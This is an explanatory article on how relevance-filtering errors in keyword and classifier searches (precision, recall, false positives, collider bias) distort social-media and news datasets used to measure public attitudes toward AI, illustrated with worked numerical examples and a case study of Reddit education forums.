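# How relevance filtering errors distort datasets of attitudes toward AI

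## How a dataset of opinions about AI is collected and filtered

Datasets of attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are collections of texts, usually social media posts or news articles, that researchers use to estimate what people think of the technology. Pollsters ask everyone in a sample the same question, whereas these datasets contain what people wrote unprompted, often over several years and in very large numbers. In *AI in the Public Eye*, Appiah and Htait (2025) used a sentiment classifier on 133,004 posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit and found that 46.09% were negative, 39.29% neutral and 14.62% positive.

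Most of what people write online has nothing to do with AI, so researchers have to pick the relevant posts out of a much larger body of text, and they will pick some wrongly. The archive is the full set of posts or articles they draw the dataset from. The relevance criterion is the written rule for which texts count as being about AI in a given study. The filter applies that rule, using a list of keywords, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), or a chain of both. It splits the archive into a kept pile and a discard pile, and everything the researchers later report about opinion comes from the kept pile.

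### From the archive to a percentage

*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies Reddit posts such as a student's complaint that her lecturer wrongly accused her of using AI in an essay. Its archive holds 22,352,353 posts and comments from 26 education subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), covering November 2022 to April 2026.

The keyword query reduced the archive to 270,929 records, about 1.2% of the total. Yüce and colleagues kept any record that contained "AI" or "ai" as a separate word, or the name of a tool on their list, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or the plagiarism checker Turnitin. The student's post was kept because it contains "AI". Of the matches, 65.1% contained "AI" and no tool name. Another 23.1% contained only a tool name, so a search for "AI" alone would have missed them.

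The next step is cleaning. Yüce and colleagues removed web addresses, formatting marks and comments by automated moderators, and they dropped records shorter than 15 tokens (roughly, words). The length rule can also remove real opinions. The records of 9 to 14 tokens that they inspected included bare links, but also opinions such as a criticism of teachers who set homework that AI can do. News articles need different treatment because a long article may discuss AI in only one paragraph. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, started with 530,445 English-language newspaper articles and removed the very short, non-English and garbled ones, which left 371,312. They then analysed only the text within two sentences of a search term, on average 84 words out of 789.

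Keyword searches cannot distinguish between different meanings of a word, so many researchers add a classifier. Yüce and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to filter the 186,305 records that matched only "AI" or "LLM" (large language model). Their instructions to the model included a test that could serve by itself as a relevance criterion. Under this test, a post is relevant only if removing the words "AI" and "LLM" would change its topic or make it noticeably less coherent. The model flagged 17,707 records as irrelevant, which left 253,222 in the whole dataset.

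Researchers then analyze the remaining texts. A topic model groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Yüce and colleagues fitted theirs before the relevance check and got 17 usable themes, including one about AI detectors and false accusations, where the student's complaint belongs. A sentiment model then gave each record a score from −1 to +1, the probability that the text is positive minus the probability that it is negative.

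The same steps can produce a much stricter filter. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, used 18 search terms to collect 595,403 posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. To count as relevant, a post had to discuss the consequences of AI for social groups, institutions, everyday practices or public outcomes, which ruled out product announcements, tutorials and marketing. Two coders labelled a first batch by hand, and further rounds brought the labelled set to 2,200 posts. A classifier trained on part of this set kept 203,657 posts, about a third of those collected. A language model then coded these posts for topic and stance. This was in effect a further filter, because the model placed only 152,485 of them within the criterion and under a substantive topic. A post recommending a chatbot for lecture notes would probably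 pass the relevance check used on Reddit but fail the one used on Weibo.

A dataset can also be filtered by community instead of by keyword. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online conflict over generative AI, collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, 21 of them polarized over AI and four of them general AI forums. This method includes posts that never use the word "AI", but it misses what people say about AI elsewhere.

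### Why AI is hard to search for

Any keyword search returns some irrelevant text. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a framework for errors in research on online behaviour, gives the example of a search for "Trump" meant to collect opinions of the US president. It returns mentions of Melania Trump and "playing a trump card", and it misses people who write "the president" instead. In the education forums, the two-letter term "AI" also stood for the computer-controlled opponent in a video game, a file type in Adobe Illustrator, a mathematics course in the International Baccalaureate and somebody's initials. "LLM" also stands for a Master of Laws. On the law school forum, the relevance check removed 28.0% of the keyword matches, compared with 6.5% overall.

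Product names can be ambiguous search terms because companies often name their models after ordinary things. Yüce and colleagues dropped "bard", "llama" and "mistral" from their list because these are also a poet, an animal and a wind. They kept "perplexity", which is also an ordinary word, because students widely use the search tool of that name and seldom mean anything else. Keeping "perplexity" may still let in some irrelevant records. Dropping "bard" excluded 434 of the 645 records that mentioned it, because they had no other match, and any of these that were about Google's chatbot were lost.

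Datasets also differ in what they count as AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) call AI "a varied and shifting concept" in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research. The search terms of Anthis and colleagues, whose texts go back to 2018, included "big data", "bot" and "autonomous vehicle". Yüce and colleagues, whose archive begins in the month ChatGPT came out, searched for none of these. Vocabulary changes too. Recent Reddit users call AI systems "clankers", a word that no list from 2022 would have contained. A search list therefore reflects one view of AI at one date, and coders who read the same post can still disagree about whether it belongs in the dataset.

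### Precision, recall and prevalence

For example, suppose an archive has 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are about AI. The relevant share of an archive, here 1%, is called its prevalence. This figure is realistic, because the records that Yüce and colleagues finally kept made up 1.1% of their archive. A filter then keeps 10,000 posts, of which 8,000 are about AI.

| | About AI | Not about AI | Total |
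|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kept pile | 8,000 | 2,000 (false positives) | 10,000 |
| Discard pile | 2,000 (false negatives) | 988,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

A false positive is a text in the kept pile that does not meet the relevance criterion. There are 2,000 here, such as posts about game opponents or law degrees, and passing mentions, which name AI in the intended sense but are about something else. A false negative, or missed post, is a text in the discard pile that does meet the criterion, and there are also 2,000 of these. Because the two errors happen to be equal in number, the kept pile has 10,000 posts, which is the correct count of posts about AI, even though a fifth of the kept posts are irrelevant.

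Precision is the share of the kept pile that is relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant texts in the archive that the filter keeps:

precision = 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000 false positives) = 80%

recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000 false negatives) = 80%

The denominator for precision is the 10,000 posts the filter kept, and for recall it is the 10,000 posts the filter should have kept. The two are equal only because of the numbers chosen for this example. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is useless here because a filter that discarded the whole archive would score 99.0%, close to this filter's 99.6%.

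Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of posts that are about AI. The filter in the table wrongly keeps 2,000 of the 990,000 irrelevant posts, or about 0.2%. If it made mistakes at the same rates on another archive of a million posts, of which only 1,000 were about AI, it would keep 800 relevant posts and about 2,020 irrelevant ones. Recall would still be 80%, but precision would fall to 28%. Precision measured on a forum where people often discuss AI is therefore a poor guide to the same filter's precision on a forum where they rarely mention it.

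Either measure alone can mislead, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gives the extreme cases: a filter that keeps everything has perfect recall, and one that keeps only its single most confident match can have perfect precision. Researchers usually combine the two in a score called F1, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, lies closer to the lower of the two, so a filter needs high values of both to score well. In the example, F1 is 0.80. For the Weibo classifier, Lai and colleagues report a precision of 0.710 and a recall of 0.795 on 280 test posts, which gives an F1 of 0.750. This recall covers only posts that the 18 search terms had already found. If those terms had caught 90% of the relevant posts on Weibo, the combined recall of the search and the classifier would be 0.90 × 0.795,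 or about 72%.

F1 has no simple meaning in words, so Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, proposed dividing it by 2 − F1. The result is the share of posts that are both kept and relevant among all those that are either. In the example, that is 8,000 out of 12,000, or two thirds, compared with an F1 of 0.80.

A worse problem for opinion research is that F1 doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes. A filter that keeps 6,667 of 10,000 relevant posts and nothing else has an F1 of 0.80. So does a filter that keeps all 10,000 along with 5,000 irrelevant posts. The first loses a third of the relevant posts, while a third of what the second keeps is irrelevant, and these errors can shift measured opinion in quite different directions. Anyone judging a dataset needs to know the filter's precision and recall.

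### Filter error and label error

A post that passes the filter can still be labeled incorrectly. Filter error is a wrong decision about whether a text belongs in the dataset, while label error is a wrong decision about the opinion the text expresses. If a sentiment model labels a sarcastic "great, another chatbot" as praise, that is a label error, because the post does belong in the dataset. If a player's complaint that "the AI in this game is terrible" enters the dataset, that is a filter error, even if the post is correctly labeled negative.

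Checking the labels cannot replace checking the filter. Coders who reread the kept posts and ask only whether each label fits the text would mark the game complaint as correctly labeled. Sen and colleagues separate the errors researchers make when selecting posts from those they make when annotating them. Lai and colleagues also report the two separately. Besides measuring their filter's precision and recall, they compared the language model's stance labels with human coding on 200 posts. The labels agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.716. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

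Labeling errors add to filtering errors. If the stance labels in the example were also right 80% of the time, whether or not a post was relevant, 6,400 of the 10,000 kept posts would be about AI and correctly labeled.

The errors also differ in how hard they are to repair. Researchers can recode a mislabeled post or remove a false positive once they notice it, because they have the text. As Sen and colleagues point out, recovering a post that the search never returned means repeating the collection, and by then its author may have deleted it or the platform may have closed its data to researchers.

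Even a perfect filter would leave other sources of error. The people who post on a platform are not a cross-section of the public, and Yüce and colleagues note that their own corpus skews male, North American and English-speaking. A platform's data interface also limits what anyone can collect. Restrictions on Twitter's interface were one reason Anthis and colleagues built their main corpus of 1,391,195 tweets from Verified accounts alone, and the corpus stops in April 2023 because the interface closed.

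## How filter errors change a measured opinion

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of posts about AI are negative, and every label is correct, so any error comes from the filter. The researcher calculates the share from the posts the filter kept, which can leave out some posts about AI and include some irrelevant ones (false positives). The reported share can therefore differ from the true share among all posts about AI.

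### Deriving the bias

In the formulas below, P is precision and R is recall. The words "found", "missed" and "false positives" stand for the share of negative posts in each of those groups. Found posts make up a fraction R of all relevant posts and a fraction P of the kept pile, so:

true share = R × found + (1 − R) × missed

reported share = P × found + (1 − P) × false positives

The bias is the reported share minus the true share. Because R × found is the same as found − (1 − R) × found, and likewise for P, a bare "found" cancels in the subtraction and leaves:

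bias = (1 − R)(found − missed) − (1 − P)(found − false positives)

The term with R is the bias from missed posts. It equals the fraction of relevant posts that the filter missed, times the gap in negativity between found and missed posts. If the missed posts are more negative, this term is below zero and the study understates criticism of AI. The term with P is the bias from false positives. It equals the fraction of kept posts that are irrelevant, times the gap in negativity between found posts and false positives. If the false positives are less negative than the found posts, they also lower the reported share of negative posts. Either term is zero if the filter makes no errors of that kind, or if the misclassified posts are exactly as negative as the found ones.

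For example, take the filter with 80% precision and 80% recall, applied to an archive with 10,000 posts about AI.

| Group | Posts | Share negative | Negative posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found | 8,000 | 30% | 2,400 |
| Missed | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 |
| False positives | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

Of the 10,000 found and missed posts, 4,000 are negative, so the true share is 40%. Of the 10,000 posts in the kept pile, 2,600 are negative, so the study reports 26%. The formula gives the same gap: 0.2 × (30 − 80) − 0.2 × (30 − 10) = −10 − 4 = −14 percentage points. Missed posts cause 10 of the 14 points.

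Suppose that 80% of the false positives are negative instead of 10%, perhaps because they are mostly complaints about computer opponents in video games. The kept pile then has 2,400 + 1,600 = 4,000 negative posts, and the study reports exactly 40%. Precision and recall have not changed. The filter still misses 1,600 critical posts about AI, but 1,600 complaints about something else have replaced them. The percentage is right, but two out of every five negative posts are not about AI, so they would mislead anyone reading them to find out what people dislike about it.

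When precision and recall are equal, as they are here, the formula shortens to (1 − P)(false positives − missed). The filter then biases the result only if false positives and missed posts differ in negativity. Researchers can measure the negativity of found posts and false positives by reading a sample of the kept pile. To measure it for missed posts, they would have to search the discard pile, which holds 990,000 posts in this example. If precision or recall changes over time, the bias changes too, even when opinion stays the same.

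### High F1 scores

A filter can have a high F1 and still bias the results substantially. In the example, the filter's F1 is 0.80 whether the study is 14 points off or exactly right. With precision and recall both at 80%, the bias could be anywhere from −20 points, if every missed post is negative and no false positive is, to +20 points, if every false positive is negative and no missed post is.

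The defence is partly right, however, because F1 limits the bias. The relevant posts that the filter finds count towards both the true and reported shares, so the shares can differ only because of the relevant posts it misses and the irrelevant posts it lets in. The bias therefore can't exceed 1 − P or 1 − R, whichever is greater. For a given F1, neither precision nor recall can be lower than F1 / (2 − F1), which Hand and colleagues proposed as a clearer replacement for F1. The worst case is therefore 33 points at an F1 of 0.80, 18 points at 0.90, 10 points at 0.95 and 2 points at 0.99. An F1 of 0.95 is enough to establish that most posts are negative if the study reports 75%, but not that opinion moved by 3 points between two years.

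The Weibo classifier's published precision of 0.710 means that 29% of the posts it kept were irrelevant. These posts could bias the measured share of negative posts by up to 29 percentage points, but only if all of them were negative and none of the relevant posts were, or the reverse. If the share of negative posts were 20 points lower among the irrelevant posts than among the relevant ones, the measured share would fall by about 6 points.

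A better filter can greatly lower the limit on bias. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) studied Reddit communities using a keyword search, which returned many posts unrelated to AI in education. The first author and GPT-4 each judged the same random sample of 150 search results. The author marked 68.0% as relevant and the model 66.7%, and they agreed on 93.3%. These percentages imply that the model wrongly dropped 6 posts and wrongly kept 4, if the author's judgments are correct. Its precision was therefore 96% and its recall about 94%, which limits the bias from this step to about 6 points. Without the model, the irrelevant posts alone could have caused a bias of up to 32 points. These figures are rough because the sample was small, and neither limit covers posts that the keywords never returned.

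F1 is an even weaker guide when researchers compare groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to redo 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science studies. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as the human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Several tasks had F1 scores above 0.93 and still produced wrong conclusions more than half the time. In the task closest to filtering, judging whether tweets were relevant, an F1 of 0.96 came with wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

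Higher F1 scores generally went with fewer wrong conclusions, but the correlation ranged from −0.46 in some tasks to almost zero in others. Most of these errors were label errors, and for many of the conclusions a small change in the labels was enough to change whether the result was significant. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how far off a simple percentage would be, but it does show that a good F1 score is weak evidence for a claim that one group is more critical than another.

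### Random errors

The common defence that filter errors are random and therefore cancel out is true of missed posts if the filter drops relevant posts at random. The missed posts are then, on average, as negative as the found ones, and even a recall of 20% causes no bias.

False positives can change the measured opinion even when they are random, because they are posts about other subjects and there is no reason for them to be as negative as posts about AI. Suppose the filter in the example missed posts at random, so that 40% of the relevant posts it found were negative, the same share as among all relevant posts. The false positives, which make up 20% of the posts it kept and are 10% negative, would still lower the reported share to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34%. False positives chosen at random from the archive move the reported share toward the share for the archive as a whole.

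False positives also make groups look more alike. Suppose 50% of teachers' posts about AI are negative, compared with 30% of students', and a fifth of the posts kept for each group are false positives, of which 10% are negative. The measured shares would be 42% for teachers and 26% for students, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16. Labeling errors have a similar effect. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random error weakens observed associations, while systematic error shifts averages in one direction.

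Filter errors are often not random. In the Reddit data on education, Yüce and colleagues found irrelevant posts concentrated in a few topics. In 12 of their 18 topics, more than 92% of posts were relevant. In four topics about careers, 12–19% of posts were irrelevant, mostly discussions of jobs and degrees related to AI. In the topic where "LLM" often meant a law degree, more than half were irrelevant. Even a filter that is accurate overall can therefore badly distort the results for one topic.

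The same happened with news about climate change. *Noise Pollution* (Mahl, von Nordheim and Guenther, 2022) compared a simple search for "climate change" or "global warming" with a search term tested against hand-coded articles. The simple search returned 97,828 articles, of which only 56% were mainly about climate change, while the tested one returned 45,532, of which 86% were. Coverage rose and fell similarly in both datasets from 2016 to 2020, so a study of the general trend would have reached much the same conclusion with either. But coverage peaked in January 2017 in one and June 2017 in the other. The irrelevant articles also formed their own topics, including one about migration and women's rights and another about economic growth, and the relative sizes of the topics differed between the two datasets.

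Search words can also select for opinion directly, because people on different sides of an issue use different words. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, point out that supporters of what was once called "gay marriage" now often call it "marriage equality", so a search for the older phrase alone would miss many of them. They also asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates, to list keywords that would find posts about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, and calculated the average sentiment of the posts each list retrieved. All 43 people had the same instructions, and almost all their keywords had a recognizable connection to the event. The averages still ranged from very negative to fairly positive, because some lists retrieved posts about the attack itself and others retrieved expressions of community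 spirit.

The choice of keywords can also change how large each side of a debate appears. *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization* (2024) compared datasets of political discussion on social media and found that keyword filtering roughly preserved the positions of the two camps but changed their relative sizes. This matters for studies of AI because a percentage of negative posts is supposed to measure the relative size of the camps.

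In debates about AI, words such as "AI slop" and "clanker" come mostly from critics. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested a list of such conflict terms as a way to select posts, using 382 posts from communities polarized over AI. The strict version of the list kept only 29.6% of the posts, and a looser one kept 40.8%. Much of the conflict was in images, memes, titles or forum context. Selecting by those words would have found mostly people who state their hostility openly, so the paper instead used every post in the chosen communities.

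Baumann and colleagues tested more directly whether language models' labeling errors are random. For each task, they compared the models' labels with simulated labels that had the same F1 score but random errors. Several models led to wrong conclusions more often than the simulated labels did, which suggests that those models' errors followed a pattern.

Errors can also cancel in one result but not in another. In the example where the study correctly reports 40%, the false positives happen to be as negative as the missed posts. Suppose the researcher also uses the dataset to measure how many posts mention job losses, and 50% of the missed posts do but only 5% of the false positives. The result would be 9 points too low, since 0.2 × (5 − 50) = −9. The same problem arises when researchers compare groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on replacing survey participants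 with language models, describes a model that scores one group slightly too high and another too low by the same amount. The overall average is correct, but the difference between the groups is off by twice the error. For regression, which estimates how one variable depends on others, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that the estimates are unbiased only if the errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables, such as among young women and among old men, and not just overall.

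### Large datasets

Datasets of posts about AI often contain hundreds of thousands of texts. Their size reduces sampling error, the chance variation that comes from looking at some posts and not others, so their results can look precise. A larger dataset doesn't reduce filter error, because the filter misclassifies posts in the same proportions however many it processes.

In the example, the usual 95% confidence interval around the reported 26% runs from about 25.1% to 26.9%. If the archive were a hundred times larger, the interval would run from about 25.9% to 26.1%, but the true share would still be 40%. A random sample of 400 relevant posts would have a margin of error of about 5 points and would usually come much closer to the true share. The filtered estimate's error of 14 points is about what one would expect from a random sample of only 12 relevant posts.

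Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, worked out why size helps so little. His formula expresses the error of an average from a non-random sample as the product of three numbers. Applied to missed posts, with recall as the fraction of the relevant posts in the sample, it reads:

error = ρ × √((1 − R) / R) × σ

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between a post being found and being negative, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of negativity across all relevant posts, which is about 0.49 when 40% of them are negative. In the example, ρ is about −0.41, because the filter tends to miss negative posts, and the square root is 0.5. Multiplying the three terms gives −0.10, which matches the 10 points caused by missed posts. The formula includes the fraction of relevant posts that the filter found, but not the number of posts.

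Even a tiny correlation between people's opinions and whether they are included in a sample can cause a large error when the sample covers a small part of a large population. Meng estimated that, with the correlation he measured in a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, answers from about 2.3 million people would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400. He calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong result.

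The same effect appears outside elections. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India with official records of how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, overestimated uptake by 37% on average. The smaller one, with a median sample of 2,700, was off by 14%. Surveys and text filters select in different ways, but both give wrong results if the people or posts they include differ from those they leave out.

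Size does solve the problem when a dataset contains nearly every relevant post. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a 99% sample gives estimates with almost no error, even if the selection was somewhat biased. Likewise, if a filter has 99% recall, meaning it finds 99% of relevant posts, the ones it misses can shift the result by at most 1 percentage point. But the size of a dataset doesn't show the filter's recall, since 200,000 posts may include 99% of the relevant ones or 30%. A large, badly filtered dataset is still useful for some purposes, such as finding examples of rare arguments about AI.

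### Associations that the filter creates

A filter can also make two unrelated things look related. Suppose an archive has 1,000 posts about AI. Half of them show technical expertise and half don't, and half of the posts in each group are angry. A researcher searches with technical terms such as "transformer" (the design behind most language models) and hostile ones such as "AI slop". For simplicity, assume the filter keeps every post that shows expertise, anger or both.

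| | Angry | Not angry | Share angry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert, kept | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Non-expert, kept | 250 | 0 | 100% |
| Non-expert, missed | 0 | 250 | 0% |

Half of the kept posts by experts are angry, and so are all of the kept posts by non-experts. The researcher might conclude that understanding AI makes people calmer, although expertise and anger are unrelated in the archive. The mistake arises because the filter missed all 250 calm posts by non-experts, such as a parent's remark about the chatbot that helps with homework. Checking the kept posts for irrelevant ones would not reveal the problem, because every kept post is about AI and precision is 100%.

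The filter also raises the overall share of angry posts, from 50% in the archive to 67% in the kept pile. The bias formula gives the same difference. Recall is 75%, and two thirds of the found posts are angry but none of the missed ones are, so the bias is 0.25 × 67, or about 17 points.

Whether the filter keeps a post depends on both expertise and anger, which makes it a collider, the statistical term for a variable that two others influence. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* explains that analyzing only the cases selected by a collider can distort the association between the variables that influence it. The problem is also known as Berkson's paradox, after the statistician who described it in hospital data (Berkson, 1946, *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*). According to the Catalog of Bias, he looked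 at whether gallbladder disease was related to diabetes, and studying only hospital patients produced a spurious association between them.

An example in *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* is closer to the keyword search. Suppose ear infections and throat infections occur independently. At an ear, nose and throat clinic, a patient without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection than one with an ear infection, because something must have brought them to the clinic. Similarly, a post in the kept pile that has no technical vocabulary was probably kept because of its anger.

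A less strict filter can also distort the relationship between expertise and anger. Suppose it keeps 80% of the posts that show expertise, anger or both, and 20% of the posts that show neither. Half of the experts in the kept posts would still be angry, but so would 80% of the non-experts. The association stays as it was in the archive only if the chance of keeping an angry expert's post times the chance of keeping a calm non-expert's post equals the chance of keeping a calm expert's post times the chance of keeping an angry non-expert's post. Here the products are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A filter that kept every expert's post and half of all the others, regardless of anger, would meet this condition. It would overstate the share of posts that come from experts but leave the relationship between expertise and anger unchanged.

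Selection can even reverse a real association. Suppose 60% of experts' posts are angry, compared with 40% of everyone else's. After the strict filter, 60% of the experts' posts would still be angry, but so would 100% of the non-experts' posts, because the filter keeps only their angry ones. King and colleagues note that a rule for selecting texts is guaranteed to avoid bias only if it is independent of the variables researchers analyze. A search list that includes both technical terms and insults violates that condition for any study of whether people who know more about AI like it less.

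## Posts that match the search words but are not about AI

False positives get into a dataset in three ways. A search term can appear inside an unrelated word, a matching word can have another meaning, or a post can mention AI only in passing. A better search rule prevents nearly all matches inside other words, and the surrounding sentence usually makes an ambiguous word's meaning clear. Passing mentions are harder to classify, because whether they belong in a dataset depends on what the researcher wants to know.

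### Letters inside another word

Short search terms cause most of these matches. The letters "ai" occur in "said", "email" and "Shanghai", so a search that ignores capitals and word boundaries matches a lot of ordinary English. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, searched 9,821 annual reports by UK companies and matched "AI" only in capitals, to exclude words like "Shanghai" and "Chairman". This would still match a heading such as "CHAIRMAN'S STATEMENT". The rule that Yüce and colleagues used would exclude that heading because it requires "AI" or "ai" to be a separate word.

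Product names can also match unrelated posts. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, counted posts that mentioned five families of AI models, using a case-insensitive search of the raw text. If they searched for Google's Gemini by name alone, they could also have counted posts about the Geminids, an annual December meteor shower that physicists, one of the groups they followed, might discuss. Their main analysis is much less prone to this error because it concerns DeepSeek, a name with hardly any other use.

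### Words with another meaning

In medicine, "AI" also stands for aromatase inhibitor, a drug that blocks estrogen production. *Aromatase-Inhibitor-Induced Musculoskeletal Inflammation Is Observed Independent of Oophorectomy* describes "AI-induced" joint pain, which affects roughly 35–50% of women who take these drugs for breast cancer. *Is There a Role for Hormonal Therapy in Men with Oligoasthenoteratozoospermia (OAT)?*, a review of treatments for male infertility, discusses which men are candidates for "AI therapy". If a patient posted that her AI side effects were unbearable, a whole-word search for "AI" would match the post, and a sentiment model would score it as strongly negative toward artificial intelligence.

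Some search lists also include words that are barely specific to AI. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) uses 208 keywords to find Reddit threads, including "Diagnosis" and "Radiology", which patients often use when they aren't discussing AI. The study found 11,981 threads by searching each thread's title, main text and top five comments, and 13,591 when it searched the top ten comments instead. Some of the extra threads may be useful, but searching more text also makes irrelevant matches more likely.

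Formal documents have the same problem. In the annual reports Jaworski and Sutton studied, "ML" could mean machine learning or, for a water company, megalitres, and "LLM" turned up as a law degree in directors' biographies. They hand-labeled 474 passages that matched their keywords, and 165 (35%) did not refer to AI. Misread abbreviations did not account for all of these, because the keyword list also included terms such as "predictive analytics", which the researchers counted only if the passage tied them to AI.

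A search for "AI" can also match ordinary words in other languages. "Ai" means "who" in Vietnamese and "to the" in Italian, and the French "j'ai" ("I have") would match a whole-word search for "ai" because such searches usually treat the apostrophe as a gap between words. Some languages also abbreviate "artificial intelligence" differently. The keyword list in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) has "KI" for German and "IA" for Spanish. A search for "AI" in those languages can therefore collect unrelated posts and miss much of the real discussion.

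Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, searched Twitter in 14 languages for the names of tools such as ChatGPT and Midjourney rather than for "AI". They then removed tweets in which the name was part of a username, tweets from before the tool's release, and tweets by accounts that looked like bots. About three quarters of the 9.2 million tweets remained. The share ranged from 61.6% in Korean to 90.7% in Dutch, and from 50.6% for the image generator Craiyon to 88.1% for Perplexity AI. These figures don't give false positive rates, because the removed tweets include bot posts as well as irrelevant ones. The release-date rule is clever, since a tweet that uses a tool's name before the tool exists must mean something else, but it keeps later tweets that use the word in its older sense.

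### What a relevance check removed from 26 education forums

The study by Yüce and colleagues shows how unevenly such noise can be distributed. Their search for "AI" and tool names matched 270,929 Reddit records. A language model checked the doubtful ones by reading the title and roughly the first 400 characters, with instructions to call a record relevant unless it was obvious noise. An audit found the first pass too strict, so a second pass restored some records. After both passes, the check had removed 17,707 records, or 6.5%.

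That percentage is lower than the error rate among the records the model checked. It checked only the 186,305 that had matched on "AI" or "LLM" alone, and it removed 9.5% of those. The other 84,624 records contained a tool name and were not checked. The tool list included Turnitin and Grammarly, which students were using long before ChatGPT, so a complaint about an ordinary plagiarism score could have stayed in the dataset.

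The table shows removals for some of the forums and topics. Each record belongs to one forum and one topic, so the forum rows and the topic rows overlap.

| Group | Records matched | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| r/LawSchool | 13,050 | 3,660 | 28.0% |
| r/gradadmissions | 4,826 | 783 | 16.2% |
| r/Professors | 64,725 | 1,760 | 2.7% |
| Topic: institutional policy and law | 1,937 | 984 | 50.8% |
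| Topic: degrees and graduate study | 14,050 | 2,633 | 18.7% |
| Topic: career anxiety | 31,198 | 5,431 | 17.4% |
| Topic: AI detection and false accusations | 27,377 | 102 | 0.4% |
| All records | 270,929 | 17,707 | 6.5% |

The relevance model removed half the records in the policy topic because "LLM" also means Master of Laws. Yüce and colleagues inspected the removed records and found mostly posts about choosing a law degree, such as one comparing Birmingham with a London university. But the model removed only 984 records from this topic and 3,660 from r/LawSchool, so most of the posts removed from r/LawSchool were in other topics.

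Career topics contained more off-topic records than legal topics. The relevance check removed 8,878 of the 51,976 records in four topics about jobs and degrees, about one in six, and these made up half of all the records it removed. A typical removed record was a complaint about a PhD or a question about admissions in which AI came up once, for instance as a line on a CV.

A low overall rate can hide rates like these because it is an average weighted by size. The policy topic held only 0.7% of all records. Even if all of them had been about law degrees, the overall rate would have risen only from 6.5% to 6.9%. Applying the overall rate to r/LawSchool would give an estimate of about 850 irrelevant records, less than a quarter of the real number.

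### What changed in the findings

The relevance check changed the overall mix of topics only slightly. Judging by the removal counts, the largest of Yüce and colleagues' five topic clusters, academic integrity, rose from 35.8% to 37.1% of records, while career anxiety fell from 17.8% to 15.7%. Comparisons between forums changed more. r/LawSchool fell from fifth to ninth among the 26 forums in number of records about AI. The check also made the results clearer for a small topic about AI replacing whole professions, where the records it removed were mostly about degrees in AI. That topic has a markedly negative median sentiment of −0.41 but attracts few replies.

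Yüce and colleagues had fitted their topic model before the check, so they refitted it on the remaining records. The five clusters were still there, but three small topics disappeared: policy and law, AI replacing professions, and an incoherent topic made up of homework questions. Matched topics from the two models had an average overlap of 0.31, meaning they shared about 12 of their 25 most typical words.

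Much of the reshuffling is probably due to ordinary instability in the model rather than the filter. When Yüce and colleagues refitted the model on the same records with a different random starting point, the overlap was only about 0.34. The policy topic is the clearest case of a filtering effect, since half of it was noise. It and the topic on replaced professions are still among the 17 published themes, with 953 and 2,304 records respectively, and conclusions about either one need more caution than conclusions about the clusters.

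Grouping posts by topic did not separate out most of the irrelevant posts in the education forums. The policy and homework topics together held only 7% of the removed records. The rest were in topics that the researchers wanted to study, because a post about job worries that mentions AI once uses much the same words as a post about losing a job to AI. These results cast doubt on an argument in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration. The study argues that false positives matter less than missed posts, because grouping by topic will probably push them into small clusters or leave them as outliers. This may work for one post that the study's language model filter let in, about photographing the annual migration of birds, because bird migration has its own vocabulary.

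A second topic model, which groups texts by overall similarity of meaning, put the law-degree posts in a topic of their own in only one of six runs.

### Dropping ambiguous product names

Researchers can delete an ambiguous word from the search list instead of checking its matches, as Yüce and colleagues did with "bard", "llama" and "mistral". This loses every relevant post that matches no other search word. "Bard" was the only match in 434 records, "llama" in 276 and "mistral" in 18. Even if all 728 had been about AI, the loss would have been 0.3% of the dataset, far smaller than the noise from the search word "AI".

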